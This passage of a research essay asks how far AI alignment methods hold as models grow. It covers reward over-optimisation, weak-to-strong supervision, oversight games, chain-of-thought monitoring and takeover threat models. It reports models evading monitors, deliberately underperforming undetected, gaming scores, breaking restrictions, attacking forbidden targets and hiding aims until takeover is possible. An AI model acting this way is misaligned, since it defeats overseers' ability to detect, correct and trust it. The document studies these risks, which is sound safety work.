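Later work has extended these results but added little about policy size. Direct alignment algorithms skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them well when GPT-4's preferences serve as the gold standard. However, a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results do not show which curve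 would extrapolate better. Smaller models were more likely to rely on simple features such as length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most roughly

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is how much true reward varies between answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), more optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks making the answers worse. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Doubling the maximum gain would take the fourth power of the data, so a developer with a thousand relevant comparisons would need about a trillion.

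Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best reward attained rose with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and this formula explained about 95 to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% and log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. All the answers came from a single 4-billion-parameter policy, so the results do not show what happens as policies grow.

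### Strong models with weak supervisors

A better reward model would not help if the people whose judgements it imitates could no longer tell good work from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting small models play the part of people:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for some task. This is the weak supervisor.
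2. Use it to label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. This score is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap, a value of 0.5. A value of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a value of one means it reached the ceiling despite the flawed labels.

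The models were from the GPT-4 family, shared an architecture and pretraining dataset, and spanned about seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. That range is as wide as the one used to fit some of the best-known scaling laws for loss. The trend differed between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Trend as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Improves |
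| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% across small gaps | Worsens |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Poor throughout |

The preference task is the closest to real alignment training, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

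Some methods improved the results, but none worked on every task. One method rewards the student for keeping its own predictions when they conflict with the supervisor's. On the language questions, with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. When supervisor and student were close in size, it helped little or even did some harm. In bootstrapping, which Leike's proposal also relies on, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then trains a larger one, and so on. Bootstrapping with two intermediate models helped considerably in chess, only slightly on the language questions and not at all on the preference task. This makes sense, because chess was the only task on which recovery fell as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

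Students were trained to imitate their supervisors, but larger students copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, though, it often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. On the preference task, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the performance gap. A developer can find that moment only with correct labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability.

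There are two reasons to expect worse results with superhuman models. Burns and colleagues' student models had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, which probably made the models' abilities easy to draw out. No such text would exist for superhuman abilities. Future models may also be very good at predicting what a human judge would say, so they could imitate the judge's errors more easily than the student models imitated a small model's errors.

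### Methods found by automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to have AI agents improve on these results. They asked nine agents to train a 4-billion-parameter model using labels from a model one-eighth its size. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a preference task. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring and sometimes gamed the score, so 97% may be somewhat too high.

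The best method also worked on judging mathematics and code. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's untrained judgement was weaker. Wen and colleagues also applied a method that had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models to the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by only half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect that they drew out the model's own judgements poorly, and they tried only a simple way of doing so. One failed attempt is weak evidence against the whole approach, but it shows that a large gain on small models can disappear in production.

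*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Anthropic's August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had better results over a smaller increase in scale. It had agents correct ten failures in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and gave each method about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For all ten failures, the selected method was still effective on a model with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters. If both models were trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, 4.7 times the parameters would mean about 22 times the compute, or 1.3 orders of magnitude.

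Methods that the agents had tuned on several benchmarks also worked on a benchmark they had never seen, but tuning on only one benchmark did not produce a method that generalised. In a separate experiment, agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together. This experiment suggests that agents can search for methods directly on larger models, but it did not test whether methods found on small models still work on larger ones.

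The agents' advantage over experienced researchers is harder to interpret, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

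### Oversight across a capability gap

Some alignment methods need an overseer while the model is in use, and that overseer may be weaker than the model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. Each model received two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. The chance that the overseer wins is

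1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

so an overseer that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. They then related these ratings to each model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able to play at all, rise in a straight line, and level off once it plays perfectly.

The table gives their estimates for a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

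| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated oversight success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the impostor in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot programs with a hidden flaw | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a role-played escape | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so the Debate figure is less impressive than it looks. Success generally falls further as the gap widens. In three of the games, however, general ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. Oversight in those games should therefore become easier if both sides improve at the same pace, though human overseers would not improve along with the models. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often mainly because more of their programs worked.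 Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

Engels and colleagues also calculated when a chain of overseers outperforms a single overseer. Suppose the target is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Suppose also that the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage against an equally able opponent. The chain divides the 800 points into equal steps, and each system that passes oversight becomes the next overseer.

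| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are better than one because each gap is smaller, but with eight steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the overseer had no advantage against an equal opponent, a single step would be best. Bootstrapping therefore helps most in tasks where detecting misbehaviour is easier than getting away with it, and even in this favourable example it fails two times out of three.

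The success rates come from lines fitted to data from existing models. The opponents were ordinary models instructed to act as adversaries in fairly simple games, so the rates are not estimates of how often real oversight would fail. The gap is measured in Elo points, and nobody has established how many Elo points a tenfold increase in compute adds.

### Monitoring chains of thought

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can infer what the reasoning model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that monitorability could be fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no incentive to keep its chain of thought easy for people to follow, and developers were devoting more and more compute to such training.

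In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests for comparing how well different models' reasoning can be monitored. A monitor's score combines the share of misbehaviour it catches with the share of good behaviour it correctly clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of good behaviour scores 0.72. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released most of the datasets and the scoring code so that other developers can run the same tests. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

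A related measure is controllability, how well a model can shape its own chain of thought when asked. Low controllability is reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot hide it either. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rose somewhat with size in two families of open models, though less among the largest. It fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. Developers were increasing both, so the overall trend seemed favourable.

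Six months later, part of that trend reversed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its reasoning much better than earlier models did, and that this ability grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not yet know why, but it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training and that the architecture is not the cause. Anyone who had extrapolated the March result would have expected more reinforcement learning to reduce controllability.

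Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's standard tests.

| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower monitorability at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall in the first row came from Astra writing shorter and less informative reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggested that the length of task Astra can complete without a chain of thought had grown about tenfold. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got past monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text, which probably limits evasion to tasks that need little reasoning.

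Experiments with smaller models suggest the opposite. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers edited a model's written steps and checked whether its answer changed. Among models with up to 14 billion parameters, larger ones followed their written steps more consistently when a problem was too long to solve without them. The researchers expect reliance on written steps to decrease for short problems, which larger models increasingly solve directly.

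The two findings are compatible if monitorability depends on how hard a task is for a particular model. As models improve, they need to write down their reasoning on fewer tasks. Monitoring would then work best on tasks near the limit of a model's ability and get steadily worse on any fixed set of tasks. A monitor's success on today's test problems would therefore be weak evidence of how well it would do on the same problems with a much stronger model.

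If future generations show similar declines, OpenAI thinks it would soon have significantly less confidence in its monitors for many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that alignment generalises. As one alternative, it is studying how to monitor a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

### Better behaviour in newer models

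The model that became harder to monitor also behaved better in most of OpenAI's tests. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) compares the two trends to a seesaw.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to work around a restriction after a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden target planted in a very hard security test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in realistic office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
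| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

These are large improvements, and OpenAI wrote several of the tests after it had finished training Astra. The first four tests are designed to make misbehaviour more likely, so their rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The last row is closer to ordinary use because it comes from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its coding agents. Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra received 34. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is probably between about 30% and 70%.

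OpenAI judged misbehaviour in those coding tasks by reading the chain of thought. Astra's reasoning is less informative, so flags could have dropped partly because misbehaviour was harder to detect. The security and office tests depend mainly on what the model did, so this problem should affect them less.

Astra's reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test more often than Sol's did, in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks against 2.8%. A model may behave better when it thinks it is being watched. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned the possibility, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The remaining tasks could still include some in which a model suspected a test without saying so. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced this suspicion in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded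 that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Other outside tests found serious failures. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly ruled it out. The model often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI has not yet established how much this affected its behaviour.

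Progress between two generations also does not show that one method keeps working as models grow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's improvement to changes ranging from the pretraining data mix to how answers are graded in reinforcement learning. Astra combines greater capability with better training methods, so the tests do not show how a stronger model would have behaved with Sol's methods. The comparison is good evidence that developers can still improve their methods fast enough to make a new model safer on many tests, but Christiano wanted to avoid relying on such continuous innovation.

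### Comparison with forecasts of loss

The record for alignment is much weaker than the record for loss, mainly because researchers have rarely made predictions that could fail.

| Measure | Range covered | Trend | Test beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation, by amount of optimisation | Up to 1,000 answers | Reward rises, then falls | Correct up to 60,000 answers |
| Over-optimisation, by reward-model size | Factor of 1,000 in parameters | Improves | None |
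| Over-optimisation, by policy size | Factor of 5 in parameters | Little change | None |
| Weak-to-strong gap recovered | Seven orders of magnitude of compute | Depends on the task | None |
| Methods from automated researchers | Models up to about 7 billion parameters | Not measured as a trend | Worked at up to 4.7 times the size, but one showed no clear gain in production |
| Oversight games | Existing chatbots | Worsens as the gap widens | None |
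| Monitorability | Several generations of OpenAI models | Worse in the newest | None |
| Misbehaviour in tests | Two generations of OpenAI models | Improves | None |

Only the first measure has been successfully forecast numerically, and that forecast did not involve increasing model size. By contrast, developers have predicted loss for models with 300 to 10,000 times the compute of the models used for the fit, in one case to within 0.2%. The automated researchers' methods have been tested on larger models, but only to see whether a method still helped, which is much easier to predict than how much it would help.

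The weak-to-strong experiments also cannot replace a forecast, despite their wide range. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language questions but not on chess, so the language results would have been a poor guide to the chess results. Loss is so predictable partly because it is averaged over a huge number of tokens. An alignment measure usually covers a few kinds of behaviour, each of which may follow its own trend, and serious failures can be so rare that 54,000 tasks produce only a few dozen of them.

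Researchers could build a better record without training new frontier models. Burns and colleagues point out that their experiment works with any pair of models, which makes it well suited to scaling laws. A team could measure the gap recovered for many small pairs, register a forecast for a pair with 100 times the compute, and then check it, as Marin does for loss. But calculating the ceiling requires correct labels, so researchers can check these forecasts only on tasks with known answers.

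## How far beyond tested systems alignment methods must hold

Even a good record of such forecasts would be based on systems too weak to seize power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests on these systems cannot show how a much stronger one will behave. If they are right, alignment methods cannot be trusted at any distance beyond the tested systems. Otherwise, how far the methods must hold depends on how fast AI improves while developers are still testing, and on whether developers agree to slow down.

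### Before and after

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future of AI into two periods. In the first, systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who try to change their goals. In the second, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Developers can test their methods only in the first period but have to rely on them in the second. The book compares this to a rocket launch, where engineers can test the parts and run simulations beforehand but can adjust very little after liftoff.

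Stronger systems will differ from weaker ones in many ways, and developers can approach most of those differences gradually. A real opportunity to take over is harder to prepare for, because no safe test can include one. Suppose a system has goals its developers did not intend and would take over if it expected to succeed. While it is weak, it behaves well because a takeover attempt would fail. An aligned system also behaves well, so developers cannot tell the two apart, however many tests they run. A simulated opportunity might help, but only if the system believes it is real.

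Smooth growth in capability does not remove this problem. Imagine four successive models whose chances of taking over, if they tried, are 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, and suppose each would try only if its chance were above 50%. The developers would see three models behave well before the fourth made an attempt that would probably succeed.

### The reply from continuity

Critics of the book reply that there are many stages between a failure that leaks someone's private data and one that kills everybody. Models develop dangerous abilities at different times, and companies give them more autonomy year by year. A method therefore has to carry over only from each generation to the next, rather than straight from a chatbot that gives out drug recipes to a superintelligence. If models were becoming more inclined to act covertly, some of them would presumably do it clumsily or too early, and people would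 see the harm grow long before it threatened everyone.

The same critics doubt that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after 200,000 AI chips had run for another 16 hours. Those numbers come from the book's story about a fictional system called Sable. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Adding the run to a model of Grok 4's size would increase its training compute by about 0.004 orders of magnitude. The critics' claim is very plausible for an increase that small, but an increase of two orders of magnitude is about 500 times as large on a log scale, and a method could get steadily worse along the way.

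The over-optimisation curves that Gao and colleagues measured are smooth, but a developer who looked only at the proxy's ratings would have seen steady improvement long after the answers had begun to get worse.

Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capability will not jump while its inputs rise gradually. If they are right, developers should have systems slightly below the threshold to study, which helps with part of this problem. But the assumption is about what models can do, and it doesn't imply that models' behavior shows what they would do with more power.

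In a more pessimistic scenario, models learn to hide hostile aims well before they can act on them. Suppose they can hide these aims reliably at 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, but takeover becomes possible only at 10²⁹. Researchers can then study naturally occurring schemers only below 10²⁷, but their methods must still work at 10²⁹, with 100 times as much effective compute. Even models just below 10²⁷ are hard to study, because they sometimes escape detection. If a new training method halves the number of schemers that researchers catch, it may have made scheming rarer or only made the schemers better at hiding.

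This scenario requires each model to let a later model act in its place, and to expect that model's success to serve its own goals. Defenders of continuity find this unlikely, which seems reasonable if successive models have different goals. Developers might even encourage early defection by offering a deal to any model that reveals itself. But models trained in similar ways could easily have similar goals.

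Visible failures would also have to lead to better methods quickly enough. If each generation of systems fails half as often as the last but each failure does ten times the damage, the expected harm grows fivefold per generation. Some defenders of continuity accept this and do not think current methods are good enough. They claim only that many smaller disasters would come before a large one.

The limited-range assumption can hold despite the before-and-after argument in two cases. Dangerous tendencies may remain detectable up to the scale at which a model could win. Or the methods may work even on tendencies that nobody can detect, but then the evidence that they work would have to come from something other than observing how models behave.

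### Whether existing techniques can scale further

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By this he means that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. The piece announced his return as head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment.

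Christiano expects the methods to succeed or fail together. Researchers can adjust training to improve how a model generalises, but very capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however the researchers set it up. Monitoring stops working once people who have only untrusted AI systems to advise them cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Better detection would reveal the problem but not fix it. If three methods each had an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be less than 3%, but it could be close to 30% if one underlying cause would defeat them all.

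One critic replied to the post that the estimate was incoherent. Christiano had written that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, so the critic thought the methods had already failed and it made no sense to ask how far they would scale. Christiano answered that existing systems will not take over, and that developers could push the same methods much harder than they do now.

The critic then argued that the alignment techniques companies use are mostly ordinary reinforcement learning with adjusted rewards, and that none of them has a real chance of scaling further. As evidence, the critic cited roughly similar rates of recent cybersecurity incidents across all the models, even though the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano counts adjusting the training environments and prompting one model to monitor another as existing techniques, and gives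 them a better chance of scaling than the critic does.

The disagreement is partly about what to call a technique and partly about whether more effort on the same methods would help. The evidence on the second question is mixed. The critic gave no figures for the incidents, and OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that changes in training can reduce misbehaviour considerably from one model generation to the next, at least in tests.

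Christiano suspects that AI will change less between now and broadly superhuman systems than it did in the past ten years, which somewhat supports the view that alignment methods need to work only over a limited range. But he would not count on learning from the failures along the way. A model that tries to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to earn a reward could be doing much the same thing as a more capable model that tries to take over the US government for the same purpose. He also warns that developers may apply existing methods too poorly to prevent a takeover, even if those methods could work in principle.

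As a backup, ARC is therefore looking for mathematical explanations of why a trained network behaves as it does, which it wants to use to predict what the network would do in situations nobody can set up in a laboratory. Success would directly answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because developers could estimate how a system would behave if it had a real chance of winning, without giving it that chance. Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

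### Orders of magnitude per year

If methods do carry over for some distance, their developers need to know how long AI will take to cover it. Twelvefold annual growth in effective compute is 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. The table shows what happens if progress speeds up, counting each "year of progress" as a twelvefold increase.

| Progress in one calendar year | Orders of magnitude | Time to cross two orders of magnitude | Growth during a three-month test |
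|---|---|---|---|
| One year's worth | 1.1 | 22 months | 1.9-fold |
| Two years' worth | 2.2 | 11 months | 3.5-fold |
| Three years' worth | 3.2 | 7 months | 6.4-fold |
| Ten years' worth | 10.8 | 2 months | 500-fold |

At the recent pace, frontier compute grows by less than a factor of two in the three months developers might spend testing a model. At ten times that pace, it grows by a factor of 500, so their results describe a system almost three orders of magnitude behind the frontier. Anthropic's automated researchers found methods that still worked on models with perhaps 1.3 orders of magnitude more compute, which is more than a year's growth at the recent pace but only about six weeks' growth at ten times that pace.

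Outside evaluators face a further delay because companies hold back their newest systems. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best publicly available model.

### The parameter r

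Progress ten times as fast as today's would require something like a software intelligence explosion. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on a number called r, which captures how steeply the returns to research diminish. Davidson gives the usual way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If efficiency triples in a year while research inputs grow 2.5-fold, r is log 3 / log 2.5, or about 1.2. Once AI does all the research, better algorithms also mean more researchers, because the same chips can run twice as many AI workers if each needs half the compute. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds enough labour to make the next one faster, but if r is below 1, good ideas become scarce faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows.

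Suppose the first doubling takes four months and research speed is proportional to the number of AI workers. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Gain in efficiency after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4-fold |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 8-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11-fold |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 68-fold |

An r of 1 and an r of 1.2 are hard to tell apart in the first year. With an r of 2, efficiency improves almost ninefold in the first nine months and 68-fold in the first year, and the formula goes to infinity before month 14. Efficiency cannot actually become infinite, so a forecast of the size of an explosion also has to assume a limit to how efficient algorithms can become.

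Estimates of r are too rough to show whether it is above or below 1. Scale-dependent algorithms inflate them, because part of the measured gain depends on extra compute that would not be available in an explosion. Davidson's illustrative correction reduces the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. If research inputs grew 2.5-fold, this would lower r from 1.3 to exactly 1. He asks AI companies to publish the figures needed to calculate the real correction.

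In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden combined guesses about the initial boost from automated researchers, the distance to the limits of software, and r. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In the terms of the earlier table, three years of progress is 3.2 orders of magnitude and ten years is 10.8.

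A range of two orders of magnitude would be much too narrow for most of these outcomes, unless developers stopped partway. A wider range alone would not be enough, because someone must still test the methods in the time available. Developers would therefore need an r clearly below 1, AI systems that can test and repair methods as fast as others improve capability, or a way to halt.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

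METR has published the best outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI.

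The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because the scores for Anthropic's earlier models were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

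If each point on the index corresponds to the same factor of effective compute, 1.9 times the old pace is about 2.1 orders of magnitude a year. The ends of METR's range, 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace, give 1.2 and 3.1 orders of magnitude a year. So METR's uncertainty about a single company's past year is as wide as the range that the limited-range assumption is supposed to cover.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in years. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the highest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might meet this threshold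 imminently. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has.

Cotra also argues that researchers must have become far more than twice as productive:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, so between 4 and 9 times.
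3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months of it, the increase in labour needed to keep up the pace may be about tenfold.

This is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. The agreement is only suggestive, since people judge their own productivity poorly and an earlier survey of the company's staff gave an average factor of 4.

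Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's figure does not show that the acceleration will feed on itself, because the figure is not a measurement of r. Anthropic's compute was still growing during the year the figure covers, and in a software intelligence explosion it would hardly grow. Cotra's second step would make an explosion harder to start. If labour and experiments matter equally and hardware is fixed, doubling the labour raises research input by a factor of only 1.4, and r has to exceed 2 for an explosion to start, unless better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

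Readers also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the pace may differ for messier work. He still considers the central result significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

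*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the speed-up was not a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, because including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The result surprised well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had written about AI timelines in 2025 and had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

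Anthropic had itself been close to reporting the same thing. In August its public risk report described a significant acceleration, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version stated this with less certainty, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. This is a discouraging precedent for planners, because a threshold set in advance is of little use if the company cannot tell within a few months whether it has crossed it.

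### Common limits based on loss

Developers could also choose to keep the range short by holding capability at a level their methods can handle until the methods improve. Pachocki proposed something like this when he published OpenAI's losses. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal in full. Developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

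He favours loss partly because it could serve as a shared benchmark no matter how much of the research AI does. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports his observation that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Mowshowitz quotes someone who argues that loss is also a better basis for pacing than compute, because so much of the recent acceleration has come from efficiency.

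Kaplan shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight but thinks a limit on loss is not enough. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises his objections. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and companies could easily evade it by changing their training so that the measured loss gets worse but the model does not. Kaplan also worries that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Some evidence supports this worry, since Anthropic, which uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

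Kaplan would therefore track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tracking these fits the limited-range assumption better than tracking loss alone, because alignment methods have to work on the finished model. The ability to evade monitoring is especially relevant to the gap between the capability level at which models can hide their aims and the level at which they could act on them. But a model that is good at evasion might also deliberately do badly when tested for it, so developers would need to elicit its full ability.

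### Comparing losses across developers

Comparing models' losses with a common limit also requires measuring them in the same unit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with negative log probabilities that add up to 900. If the first model's tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the second model's tokenizer divides it into 1,300, its loss per token is 0.69, so it appears to have reached Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70.

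OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. They are right that the arithmetic is easy. If the file is 4,000 bytes long, both models have a loss of 0.225 per byte, whichever tokenizer they use. Choosing the text is harder. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that loss depends on the distribution of the test data as well as on the tokenizer. Every developer would have to measure loss on the same text and keep that text, and anything very similar, out of its training data. OpenAI can do this with its own private code, but its competitors could use that code only if OpenAI gave it to them.

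O'Shei also objects that loss cannot show what an AI agent will do once it has access to real systems, and prefers limits based on tests of behaviour in isolated environments. Those tests have the weakness Yudkowsky and Soares describe, whereas a model's loss does not depend on whether it chooses to behave well. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder than most other measures to manipulate by accident or under mild temptation, though a developer who sets out to manipulate it can do so easily.

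### What a limit would have to achieve

A limit on finished models could make the eventual step larger. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, warns that companies would keep improving their algorithms while they waited. Suppose a limit holds for two years, and each year algorithms improve threefold and available compute grows fourfold. The first model after the limit could then have 144 times the effective compute of the last model before it, a jump of 2.2 orders of magnitude with no tested systems in between. Pachocki's successive limits would avoid this only if developers set them close together and tested a model at each one.

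Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute that companies may use, or require a delay before they deploy new models. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) develop a related idea, which is to restrict the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. Companies could still use the rest for safety work and some kinds of product development. Because companies would have an incentive to relabel their research, Westover and Sheffield prefer a definition that is too broad to one that is too narrow. Such a restriction would slow the accumulation of algorithms as well as the training of models, so capabilities would jump less when it ended.

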